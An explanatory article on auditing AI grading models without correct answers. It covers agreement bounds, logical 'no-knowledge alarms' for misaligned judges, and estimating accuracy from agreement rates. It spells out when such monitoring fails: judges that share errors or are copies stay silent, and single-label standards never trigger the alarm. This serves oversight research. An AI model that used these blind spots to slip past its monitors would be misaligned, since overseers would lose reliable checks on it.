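# Auditing AI judges and deployed AI systems without correct answers

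## What is the problem of judging a judge without an answer key?

Companies that run language models, the systems behind chatbots, often have a second language model grade what the first one writes. Practitioners call this LLM-as-a-judge. For example, a firm's support assistant might answer 5,000 customer questions a day. A grading model reads each exchange and marks the answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the firm tracks the share of acceptable answers on a dashboard. Nobody checks the grades. If a person needed three minutes to check each one, a day's grades would take 250 hours, and the firm uses a grading model to avoid that work.

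Suppose the dashboard shows that 92% of answers are acceptable. It may be that 92% really are acceptable and the grader makes no mistakes. Or it may be that only 80% are, and the grader passes all of those along with 60% of the bad ones, which also gives 92% (80 + 0.6 × 20). The firm would want to react very differently in these two cases, but it can't tell them apart from the grades alone.

Grading models make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), they tend to favour their own output and certain writing styles, and their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. Yet, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes, most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or patch it with rules of thumb, such as asking the same question in several wordings.

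### The auditor's table

A judge is any person or system that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an item. To find out how good the firm's judge is, an auditor receives a table with one row per item (each answer by the assistant) and one column per judge. The entry $x_{ij}$ is the label that judge $j$ gave to item $i$. The firm's table grows by 5,000 rows a day and has one column. A second grading model or a human reviewer would add another column.

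The table lacks the answer key, which is the correct label $y_i$ for each row. Statisticians call such items unlabeled data, a slightly confusing name, since the judges have labeled them. The auditor can't compute any judge's accuracy without $y_i$, because accuracy is how often a judge's label matches $y_i$.

Why not hire a judge for the judge? Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, describes the result as "infinite monitoring chains". If nobody knows the correct decisions, and nobody wants to take the first judge on trust, then the second judge is in exactly the same position, and so is the third. With two labels it's easy to see how little the extra level buys. A supervisor who marks the grade "acceptable" as wrong has thereby declared the answer unacceptable. So the supervisor's verdicts translate into labels for the original items, and the supervisor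 turns out to be one more column in the same table. Ten levels of supervision above the grader would give the auditor eleven columns and still no answer key. (With three or more labels, "wrong" doesn't pick out a replacement, but the supervisor is still only adding an opinion about the same rows.)

In practice, the chain of judges usually ends with people. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls assessing the evaluator "meta-evaluation" and notes that researchers often treat human preferences as the gold standard, the reference they take to be correct. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for instance, assessed 54 model judges against human annotators, with three people annotating each of 200 samples. Stopping there is sensible, but people are judges too, and they sometimes disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel cites an 80% agreement rate between human graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people and models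 compare pairs of chatbot answers. When two graders disagreed, at least one was wrong or the comparison had no correct answer.

### Complex work, short verdicts

Auditing a judge can be like marking a multiple-choice test, because the judge chooses from a few possible verdicts even when the work it reviews, such as a support answer or a computer program, can go wrong in countless ways. In the MT-Bench comparisons, the verdict is "model A", "model B" or "tie". In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), committees of language models review database queries, and a query passes only if every member accepts it.

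Corrada-Emmanuel argues that the regress makes this format inevitable, because an evaluation that also covers the evaluators ends up marking verdicts, and verdicts come from a short list. "Inevitable" seems a bit strong, since one judge could write a page of criticism and another could criticise it in turn. But anyone who wants to count errors eventually has to sort the prose into categories.

The sorting loses information. If one judge rejects an answer because it quotes the wrong refund and another rejects it because it is rude, the table records that they agree. Comparing judges with one another also cannot settle whether "acceptable" was a sensible thing to ask about, which is a question about the test's validity.

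### Why the answers are missing

The simplest reason for not having an answer key is cost: someone could check each grade, but the firm has decided not to pay for it. The problem can be more serious in medicine. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which only some patients received the definitive test, because it was expensive or invasive, or because patients refused it.

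Paying to have a small sample checked solves most or all of this problem. Checking 200 of the day's 5,000 grades takes ten hours, and if the auditor picks the 200 at random, their error rate gives an estimate for the rest. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that doctors usually take tissue to confirm a cancer only when they already suspect one, so the patients they test this way don't resemble the others. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call the resulting error "verification bias". A firm that checked only the answers customers complained about would introduce the same bias.

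Other answers arrive late. When a model judges that a loan applicant will repay, nobody can check that judgment for a few years, and paying for a sample of answers doesn't shorten the wait. The lender can check how the judge did on old loans whose outcomes are known, which helps to the extent that this year's applicants resemble the earlier ones. It can also pay an expert for a forecast, but that forecast is another judgment that can't be checked yet.

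Some questions are ones that no available person can answer. Corrada-Emmanuel is concerned with supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors, but medicine has more ordinary examples. No gold standard exists for latent tuberculosis infection, and researchers evaluate new malaria tests against expert microscopists, whose own accuracy they usually don't know. In such cases, paying people to label a sample only provides more opinions. Those may be worth having if the people are better than the judge under audit, but the auditor then has to say how much better, which means judging those people without an answer key too.

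It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an answer key is missing because it would be expensive to make or because experts don't know the right answers. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, board-certified radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, individual radiologists scored 0.51 for fractures and only 0.18 for nodules. A hospital that pays one radiologist to label nodules therefore still lacks a reliable answer key.

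### Accuracy and agreement

An auditor needs the answer key to compute three of the five quantities that recur in this subject, but can compute the other two directly from the table.

| Quantity | Definition | Needs the answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judge $j$ | share of all items with $x_{ij} = y_i$ | yes |
| Label accuracy of judge $j$ on label $\ell$ | among items whose correct label is $\ell$, the share that judge $j$ labels $\ell$ | yes |
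| Prevalence of label $\ell$ | share of all items whose correct label is $\ell$ | yes |
| Agreement rate of judges $j$ and $k$ | share of all items with $x_{ij} = x_{ik}$ | no |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement rate, corrected for chance | no |

Accuracy is the average of the label accuracies, weighted by prevalence: $a_j = \sum_\ell \pi_\ell\, a_{j\ell}$, where $a_j$ is accuracy, $a_{j\ell}$ is label accuracy and $\pi_\ell$ is prevalence. A useless judge can therefore have high accuracy. If 95% of the assistant's answers are acceptable, a grader that passes everything has an accuracy of 95%, but its label accuracy is zero on unacceptable answers, the ones it is meant to catch. In medicine, the two label accuracies of a yes-or-no test have separate names: sensitivity (for people who have the condition) and specificity (for people who don't).

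The agreement rate has a similar weakness. Two judges who both say "acceptable" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads a word. Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recount:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each judge kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. $p_e$ is calculated by multiplying the two judges' shares for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

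Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, supply data for a worked example. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Readers 1 and 3 both found it in 53 men and both found none in 1,572, so they agreed on 1,625 men, or 96%. Reader 1 found thickening in 88 men altogether and reader 3 in 85. Chance agreement is therefore

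$$p_e = \frac{88}{1692}\cdot\frac{85}{1692} + \frac{1604}{1692}\cdot\frac{1607}{1692} \approx 0.903$$

and $\kappa = (0.960 - 0.903)/(1 - 0.903) \approx 0.59$. In a study of children's chest X-rays in Kenya, *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, two readers scored image quality and also agreed 96% of the time, but their kappa was 0.15. About 96% of those images were adequate, which left chance to account for almost all of the agreement.

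Kappa measures how much judges agree beyond chance, not how accurate they are. Walter and Irwig warn that it tends to fall when prevalence is very high or very low, even if the judges' error rates stay the same. If two judges each label 90% of good items and 90% of bad items correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of items whatever the prevalence. But kappa is 0.64 when half the items are bad and 0.25 when 5% are. Judges can also agree often because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. Reader 2 agreed less with the other two radiologists, and Walter and Irwig's model estimates the highest error rates for that reader, but they add that the data would also fit readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes.

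Four items are enough to show how far agreement and accuracy can come apart.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | One possible key | Another possible key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| 2 | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable | acceptable |
| 3 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| 4 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

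The agreement rate is 100% and kappa is 1. Both judges are right about every item under one key and wrong about every item under the other. The auditor sees only the two middle columns, A's and B's labels, which are the same in either case and would fit fourteen other keys as well. More rows wouldn't help, because even four million rows of complete agreement would be compatible with a key that reverses every label.

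### From X-rays to language models

Doctors faced this problem long before AI judges existed. In the 1940s, public health officials screened large populations for tuberculosis by X-ray and wanted to know whether cheap miniature films were as good as the standard large ones. To score the films, an investigator had to know which people had signs of the disease, but could find out only by looking at the films. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, called this "a vicious circle". Investigators usually chose one technique as the standard and scored the others against it. Yerushalmy objected that this assumes the standard is always right and delays the discovery of anything better.

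His data came from about 1,200 people, X-rayed with four kinds of film, and five experts who read every film. On the large films alone, one reader called 56 of 1,256 positive and another called 100. On his first pass, one of the readers missed 22% of the cases he called positive on a second pass through the same films. Anyone who marked the miniature films against this reader's opinion would have mistaken his inconsistency for a fault in the film.

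Yerushalmy instead pooled all 20 readings of each person (five readers, four films) and counted as positive anyone with 11 or more positive readings. That gave 62 people, and so a maximum of 310 positive readings for each kind of film. The large film scored 250 and each of its three rivals 259, so the supposed standard had no advantage. The pooled vote is itself a judge, and it misses any lesion that most of the readers miss. Yerushalmy granted that it left out some real cases, but he checked and found no sign that it did so more often for one kind of film than for another. This is enough to rank the films, but it doesn't give the accuracy of any of them.

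The difficulty persisted as medicine advanced. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a statistical model to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unavailable. Machine learning researchers later used that model for crowdsourcing, where they paid many people online to label the same items and some answered at random. A common defence was to include items with known answers, which still requires a very small answer key.

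Language models have made extra judges cheap. *Who judges the judges?* describes a panel that Verga and colleagues built in 2024 from smaller models of different families. The panel's verdicts tracked human judgements more closely than a single large model's did, at a seventh of the cost. Verga and colleagues could establish this because they had human judgements to compare with. The firm with 5,000 unmarked grades a day has none. A panel would give it several sets of grades instead of one, but it could learn about the judges only from how those grades agree and disagree.

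## What can agreement and disagreement prove by logic alone?

If two judges give the same item different labels, at least one is wrong. Suppose the firm adds a second grading model, and the two models agree on 4,000 of the day's 5,000 answers. They may both be right on all 4,000, but at most one is right on each of the other 1,000. Together they have at most 9,000 correct grades out of 10,000, so their average accuracy is at most 90%.

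### The agreement bound

The same count works for any agreement rate $A$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two judges' accuracies, then

$$\frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{2A + (1-A)}{2} \;=\; \frac{1+A}{2}$$

This assumes only that each item has one correct label, and nothing about how the judges work or why they make mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel cites 80% agreement between human experts on MT-Bench, so the experts' average accuracy is at most 90% on the comparisons behind that figure. One expert in a pair could be perfect, but the other would then be right only 80% of the time.

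With more than two judges, counting item by item can give a tighter limit on accuracy. When three judges give three different labels, at most one is right, so their average accuracy on that item is at most a third. Applying the formula to each pair would only show that it is at most a half.

The bound is an upper limit on the judges' average accuracy, which may be far lower. If there are only two labels, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree, so 80% agreement puts the average accuracy between 10% and 90%. With three labels, both judges can be wrong when they disagree, so the lower limit drops to zero. Complete agreement raises the upper limit to 100% and rules out no level of accuracy, as with the four-item table in the previous section. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a method on this asymmetry between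 agreement and disagreement.

The method is needed because the simple bound applies only to overall accuracy, which can be high even for a useless grader. Bounding label accuracy takes more careful counting.

### One judge, ten items

Suppose a judge labels ten items, four as a and six as b. An "evaluation" of this judge consists of three whole numbers that the auditor doesn't know: $Q_a$, the number of items whose correct label is a; $c_a$, the number of items the judge correctly labels a; and $c_b$, the number it correctly labels b.

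Before the auditor looks at the votes, 286 evaluations are possible (11 × 12 × 13 / 6). The judge cast only four votes for a and six for b, so $c_a$ can't exceed 4 and $c_b$ can't exceed 6. This leaves 210 evaluations. Corrada-Emmanuel's paper gives these two figures as 285 and 235 in one passage and as 286 and 210 in a later one. Direct counting confirms the later pair.

An equality then removes most of the rest. Every item whose correct label is a received either a correct a vote or a mistaken b vote, so

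$$Q_a = c_a + (6 - c_b)$$

The evaluation $c_a = 3$, $c_b = 1$, $Q_a = 7$ satisfies both inequalities but is impossible. If only one b vote is correct, the other five were for items whose correct answer is a. Adding the three correct a votes makes eight such items, not seven. $c_a$ can take five values (0 to 4) and $c_b$ can take seven (0 to 6), and these two numbers determine $Q_a$, so 5 × 7 = 35 evaluations remain possible.

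The 35 include a perfect judge, if the key has four a's, and a judge who is wrong about every item, if the key has six. A single judge's totals therefore never prove that the judge is bad. But they do limit how well it could have done, given the number of a's in the key. For example, if six items are really a, a judge with four a votes must have missed at least two of them.

### How the alarm works

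A second judge brings its own surviving evaluations, and both judges face the same key. A no-knowledge alarm is a test that uses this to prove, from the judges' decisions alone, that they can't all meet a stated accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel's procedure goes as follows:

1. Assume how many items of each label the answer key contains, say six a's and four b's.
2. For each judge, list the numbers of correct votes it could have on each label.
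3. Strike out the entries that break the counting equalities.
4. Check whether every judge still has an entry that meets the threshold on all labels at once.
5. Repeat for every other possible set of counts. If no set lets all the judges pass, raise the alarm.

The auditor needs to guess only how many items have each label, not which items have it. There are 11 possible sets of counts for ten items with two labels, and 351 for 25 items with three.

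Corrada-Emmanuel has also published the method as a software package, NTQR. In one example from NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, two judges label ten items, and each must be right on more than half of the items of each label. One judge votes a twice and b eight times, and the other does the opposite. The first judge's two a votes can cover more than half of the a's only if there are at most three a's. Likewise, the second judge's two b votes are enough only if there are at most three b's. Ten items can't meet both limits, so at least one judge fails and the alarm goes off. If the judges instead cast two and three a votes, any answer key with at most three a's would let both pass, so the alarm does not go off.

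This reasoning gives a shortcut for the whole procedure. If $Q$ items have a label, a judge that gave that label $R$ votes can be right on at most $R/Q$ of them, or 100% if $R$ exceeds $Q$. The judge can reach this maximum on every label at once, because its surplus votes for some labels exactly fill the gaps in the others. The largest number of items that the key can assign to a label is therefore the smallest number of votes any judge gave that label, divided by the threshold and rounded down. If these maximums add up to less than the total number of items, the alarm fires.

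NTQR's three-label example provides a check on the shortcut. Two judges label ten items, with totals of (5, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 5). The smaller of the two totals for each label is 2, 3 and 2, so if both judges are right on more than half of the items of each label, the answer key has at most 3, 5 and 3 items of each. Only (2, 5, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 5, 2) fit these limits and add up to ten, and the software lists the same three keys.

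For a large table, rounding hardly matters, and the highest threshold that the judges could all meet is the sum of each label's smallest vote share. Suppose the firm's first grader passes 92% of answers and the second passes 80%. The smallest shares are 80% for "acceptable" and 8% for "unacceptable", which add up to 88%. The firm has then proved, without checking any answers, that at least one grader has a label accuracy no higher than about 88% on at least one label. This would disprove an assumption that both graders are 95% accurate on each label, but it wouldn't rule out that a grader is worse than a coin flip.

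Apart from rounding, an alarm that uses only the judges' vote totals can't fire at any threshold below the rate at which two judges agree. Whenever they agree on a label, both have voted for it, so the smaller of their two totals for that label is at least the number of times they agreed on it. If two judges agree on 80% of items, they will pass at a 75% threshold even if both are useless.

### The MT-Bench example

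Corrada-Emmanuel's main demonstration uses 25 of the MT-Bench comparisons, with the labels a, b and tie. As Corrada-Emmanuel explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms*, 269 comparisons had votes from at least two human experts, and 25 of those also had grades from both GPT-4 and a panel made up of the benchmark's own authors. The auditor sees these totals:

| Judge | a | b | tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
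| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

*Logical Consistency* reports that an alarm set anywhere above about 46% would fire on these totals, and *No-Knowledge Alarms* reports that an alarm set at 50% does. Both claims appear to be wrong. The following check uses only arithmetic and isn't in either paper.

Suppose the correct key has 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties. *No-Knowledge Alarms* also includes a count of how often each pair of votes occurred, and one can distribute those pairs over the key like this:

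| Panel's vote | GPT-4's vote | Comparisons | Correct label a | Correct label b | Correct label tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| tie | a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tie | b | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| tie | tie | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 25 | 6 | 15 | 4 |

The panel is then right on 5 of the 6 a's, 10 of the 15 b's and all 4 ties. GPT-4 is right on 4 of the 6 a's, all 15 b's and 3 of the 4 ties. The lowest of these six label accuracies is two thirds, so an alarm set at 46%, 50% or 60% cannot go off.

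The alarm does fire if each judge must get more than two thirds of the items with each label right. GPT-4 cast only four a votes, so it can meet that requirement only if there are at most five a's. By the same reasoning, the panel's ten b votes limit the b's to 14, and GPT-4's three tie votes limit the ties to four. The answer key could then cover at most 23 items, but it must cover 25.

At the 50% threshold, the same arithmetic on the vote totals rules out all but 27 of the 351 possible keys. The key that Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates, with 8 a's, 9 b's and 8 ties, is ruled out because GPT-4 voted for a tie only three times, so it can be right on at most three of the eight ties. He is therefore right that the judges fail at that key, but the alarm goes off only if they fail at all 351.

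The mistake is probably in the calculation for this example, since the method is sound and NTQR's smaller examples come out right. Neither paper appears to have a corrected version. *No-Knowledge Alarms* also swaps the two judges' names, but the list of individual votes in *Logical Consistency* supports the assignment above. That list differs slightly from the totals, giving GPT-4 5 a's, 18 b's and 2 ties, but with those counts the highest threshold both judges could meet is still two thirds.

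Corrada-Emmanuel made an answer key for these comparisons from a weighted majority of the human experts' votes. By his count, the panel was right on only 25% of the comparisons where the experts preferred *a*, and GPT-4 was right on only 14% of those they called ties. If the experts were right, both judges failed the 50% standard, and an alarm set at 50% would not have detected this.

### Three models grading arithmetic

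In an earlier test, the alarm did fire at 50%. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) had three commercial models of the time judge whether another model, Google's PaLM 2, had correctly answered arithmetic problems with several steps. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* describes the data. The original set had 300 problems, and 281 remained after the removal of 19 that had a right answer with faulty reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning. Most of PaLM 2's answers were wrong because the dataset's creators wanted to study how models find mistakes.

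The answer key was available in this case, so we can compare what the totals prove with how accurate the judges actually were. The accuracies below come from the published vote counts.

| Judge | Votes "wrong" | Votes "right" | Accuracy on the 237 wrong answers | Accuracy on the 44 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 135 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 254 | 11% | 98% |
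| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 47 | 89% | 48% |

Only Claude judged more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong answers correctly. Mistral passed nearly every answer, while GPT-4 rejected many, including slightly more than half of the right ones.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues ran the alarm on each pair of judges with a threshold of 50%, and it fired only for Mistral and GPT-4. The shortcut shows why. Mistral's 27 "wrong" votes can be more than half of the wrong answers only if there are at most 53 wrong answers, and GPT-4's 47 "right" votes can be more than half of the right answers only if there are at most 93 right answers. Those limits allow at most 146 answers in total, but there were 281, so the two judges can't both be above 50% on both right and wrong answers.

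Mistral caught only 26 of the 237 wrong answers, but the alarm did not go off for Claude and Mistral because both could have met the standard if PaLM 2 had made between 12 and 53 mistakes. It did not go off for Claude and GPT-4 either, because their totals are consistent with both passing under any answer key with at least 188 wrong answers, as the real key has. GPT-4 did fail narrowly, but its totals don't show that.

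Outside information about the key can make the alarm much more sensitive. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that an auditor may know a plausible range for the prevalence. Here, anyone could check a few dozen answers with a calculator and see that most are wrong. If the auditor rules out keys with 53 or fewer wrong answers, the alarm also fires for Claude and Mistral.

NTQR's documentation also describes the reverse use. An auditor who is confident that the judges meet a threshold can see which answer keys remain possible and use them to estimate the prevalence. That estimate can be wrong if the judges don't meet the threshold. For example, someone who trusted Claude and Mistral to be right on more than half of each kind of answer would conclude that PaLM 2 made at most 53 mistakes, when it made 237.

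### What pairs of votes add

The alarms so far used only each judge's totals, which don't show which items the judges disagreed on. *No-Knowledge Alarms* gives an example where this information matters. Two judges each label 20 comparisons, and both call ten of them "a" and ten of them ties. Based on the totals alone, both could be perfect. But if one said "tie" whenever the other said "a", they never agreed. By the agreement bound, their average accuracy is then at most 50%, and they can't each be right on more than half of the items of each label.

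To include this information, the auditor fills in a table like the one for MT-Bench above, with a row for each pair of votes and a column for each possible correct label. Each row must add up to the number of times that pair of votes occurred, and each column to the number of items with that label in the assumed key. Adding the cells where a judge's vote matches the column's label gives that judge's correct votes. If the table cannot be filled in with non-negative whole numbers so that both judges pass, the auditor can rule out that key. Each judge's totals follow from the pair counts, so this check excludes every evaluation that the totals exclude, and possibly more.

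How much more the pair counts exclude depends on the data. In the MT-Bench example, the published pair counts change nothing, since the table above already matches them. With the slightly different votes in the item list, they lower the highest threshold both judges could meet from two thirds to 62.5%. In the arithmetic test, pair counts wouldn't have triggered the alarm at 50% for either of the pairs that hadn't already triggered it. For instance, if 27 answers were wrong and 254 were right, the counts for Claude and Mistral would be consistent with both having judged more than half of each kind correctly.

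The auditor can go on to triples of votes and larger groups, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. For three judges, three labels and 20 items, NTQR's *The Possible and Consistent Evaluation Sets* gives about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ possible evaluations at a single assumed key. The alarm depends only on whether any solution exists. Because all the conditions are linear, standard linear programming software can check this without listing every possibility. Corrada-Emmanuel says in NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* that such a calculation takes under a second.

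### Why correlated errors don't break the logic

Most statistical methods for evaluating AI judges make an assumption about how the judges' mistakes are related. They usually assume conditional independence, which means that among items with the same correct label, one judge's errors don't help predict another's. Real judges often violate this assumption. In the arithmetic test, all three models accepted the same 15 wrong answers, whereas independent mistakes at their individual error rates would have produced about 10 such cases.

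The alarm needs no such assumption, because it involves no probabilities. The procedure considers every way the votes could have been right or wrong, including cases where the judges are wrong together. If all the judges meet the threshold in none of these cases, it doesn't matter how likely each case was. This is why Corrada-Emmanuel can claim that the alarm has no false positives.

Correlated errors can't make the alarm falsely prove a failure, but they can hide one, because the alarm depends on disagreement and judges that share mistakes disagree less. In the extreme case, if a firm runs three copies of the same bad grader, their grades are identical and the alarm can't fire at any threshold.

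### A proposed answer key is one more judge

Sometimes an auditor receives an answer key, for instance from a contractor or a committee of experts, but has no reason to trust it. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests adding it to the table as one more column. If two judges trigger the alarm only once the key is added, then the two judges and the key can't all meet the threshold. The error may be in the key or in the judges, and logic alone can't show which.

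When a company reports that its judge is "85% accurate", it has usually measured how often the judge agrees with an answer key that people made. If the key is wrong on 5% of items, the judge's true accuracy lies between 80% and 90%, because only those items can make it differ from the reported figure. If the key is wrong on 20%, the range is 65% to 95% (a perfect judge would agree with such a key on only 80% of items), so the reported figure is consistent with both a mediocre judge and one that is better than the key.

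Researchers may have no way to know the key's error rate. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that, as a minimum standard for scientific work, those who build a key from the votes of disagreeing experts should report the highest $x$ for which the votes are consistent with every expert being at least $x$% correct on every label. This would be more informative than an agreement rate alone because it concerns accuracy and takes the separate labels into account. However, readers could easily mistake "consistent with 90% accuracy" for evidence that the experts are accurate, when $x$ is only an upper limit on the lowest accuracy of any expert on any label, and the same votes may also be consistent with 10%.

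In the MT-Bench example, adding the human majority as a third judge does not affect an alarm based on totals. The majority chose a 4 times, b 14 times and a tie 7 times, and none of these totals is below the lower of the panel's and GPT-4's totals for the same label. Even with totals that differ this much, all three judges could still be right on two thirds of the items that truly belong to each label.

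### What the alarm can't tell the auditor

The alarm fires only when the judges disagree. When it does, the auditor knows that at least one judge is failing but not which one to replace. For Mistral and GPT-4, that depends on how many of PaLM 2's answers were wrong, which the auditor can't tell without the answer key. If at most 53 were wrong, GPT-4 must be failing; if at least 188 were, Mistral must be; and anywhere in between, both are. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which can't locate the fire or put it out.

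A silent alarm is much weaker evidence. It means that some answer key exists under which every judge would pass, and that key may be nothing like the real one. The alarm can stay silent even when one judge is behaving correctly. With Claude and two copies of Mistral as judges, it would have been silent at 50%, although Claude met the standard and the other two missed nearly 90% of the wrong answers. NTQR's documentation, which suggests using at least three judges, is therefore too optimistic in saying that the alarm will fire as long as one of them is behaving correctly. A silent alarm is not strong enough evidence to cite in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its use.

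The auditor also cannot use the alarm to test judges on a single label. Suppose a firm requires only that its graders catch more than 90% of unacceptable answers, whatever they do with the acceptable ones. As long as each grader flagged at least one answer, some possible answer key has so few unacceptable answers that every grader could have caught them all, so this requirement never triggers the alarm. The alarm works only when the judges have to do well on several labels at once, because a key that makes one label easy for a judge then makes another one hard.

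Concluding that a judge is bad because the alarm fired also assumes that each item has a correct label. The alarm itself proves only that no answer key exists under which all the judges meet the threshold. A judge may be bad, or the question may have no right answer, as seems possible when people compare two chatbot answers in a role-playing exercise. Even if a right answer exists, the judges may have been asked the wrong question, and comparing them with each other cannot reveal that.

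Finally, the person or program carrying out the logic can make mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges this in NTQR's documentation, on a page about checking the package's own calculations. He calls the verification "patchy" and the question of who judges the judges "inescapable". The 46% figure is an example of such a mistake. A reader can catch it because the MT-Bench example is small enough to redo by hand, which wouldn't be true of a panel of ten judges grading thousands of items.

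Logic alone can only set upper limits on judges' accuracy, and only when the judges disagree. It can't produce a best guess of how accurate each judge is, because the evaluations consistent with the judges' answers are all equally possible, from those where the judges do very well to those where they do very badly. Favoring some evaluations over others requires an assumption about how judges err, such as the independence of errors that Platanios and colleagues assumed when they derived error rates from agreement rates.

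## How can agreement rates be turned into accuracy estimates?

If judges make their mistakes independently, their agreement rates are enough to work out how accurate each of them is. Suppose the firm runs three graders on the same answers. Each is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable answers, and their mistakes are conditionally independent. Two graders with accuracies $p$ and $q$ agree when both are right or, since there are only two labels, when both are wrong. Their agreement rate is therefore

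$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

which rearranges to

$$2a - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

The judge's edge over guessing is $2p-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. For each pair of judges, the auditor knows the product of their edges but neither edge separately.

Three graders form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown edges $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. To isolate the first, multiply the equations for the two pairs that include grader 1 and divide by the equation for the other pair:

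$$u_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $u_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$ and $u_1 = 0.8$. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other two edges, 0.6 and 0.4. The accuracies are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, calculated without checking any answers. Using logic alone, the auditor could conclude from the 74% agreement only that the first two graders' average accuracy was between 13% and 87%.

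### The mirror solution

The equation gives $u_1^2$, so $u_1$ could also be −0.8. The other edges are then −0.6 and −0.4, and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three graders this bad would agree exactly as often as the three good ones. This is the same ambiguity as the reversed answer key in the four-item table, and no amount of extra data removes it.

The auditor has to rule it out by assumption, usually that most judges are better than chance. In this example, all three pairs agree more than half the time, so the edges all have the same sign and the auditor only needs to assume that one judge is better than chance. If some pairs agree less than half the time, the judges fall into two groups, and the auditor has to say which group is better.

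This usually seems safe, but not always. In the arithmetic test described earlier, Mistral Large accepted nearly every answer when most were wrong, so it graded only 25% of the answers correctly. A panel with two graders like that would have a majority below chance.

### Too few judges, or judges who guess

With two judges, the auditor has one equation for two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, 1.0 and 0.74, or 0.85 for both. The accuracies are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited unlabeled data wouldn't determine them.

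A third grader helps only if it does better (or worse) than guessing. Suppose grader 1 is 90% accurate and the other two are 55% accurate. Graders 2 and 3 then agree on 50.5% of answers, and the formula for $u_1^2$ divides by $2 \times 0.505 - 1 = 0.01$. With a day's 5,000 answers, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about 0.7 percentage points. If the measured rate is 51%, the estimate of grader 1's accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. If it is 50.3%, the estimate is above 100%, and if it is below 50%, the equation has no solution. With the original three graders, the same half-point error in $a_{23}$ would move the estimate by less than one point.

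An auditor can't make up for two poor judges by adding a good one. The good judge's accuracy becomes impossible to estimate, because the estimate depends on its agreement with two judges that are barely better than guessing.

### Separate accuracies for each label

The derivation assumed that each judge is equally accurate on both labels, which real judges often aren't. If Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo had the accuracies on each label that they had in the arithmetic test, and made independent mistakes, the formula would put GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at 138%.

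A more realistic model gives each judge two unknown accuracies, one per label. Adding the prevalence gives $2R + 1$ unknowns for $R$ judges. The data consist of how often each pattern of votes occurs. With two labels there are $2^R$ patterns, and since their shares add up to one, they provide $2^R - 1$ separate quantities. Walter and Irwig set the two counts side by side:

| Judges | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
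|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three judges are again the minimum, and Walter and Irwig find that this holds for any number of labels. Even when there are enough equations, they are useless if the judges guess, and the mirror solution remains.

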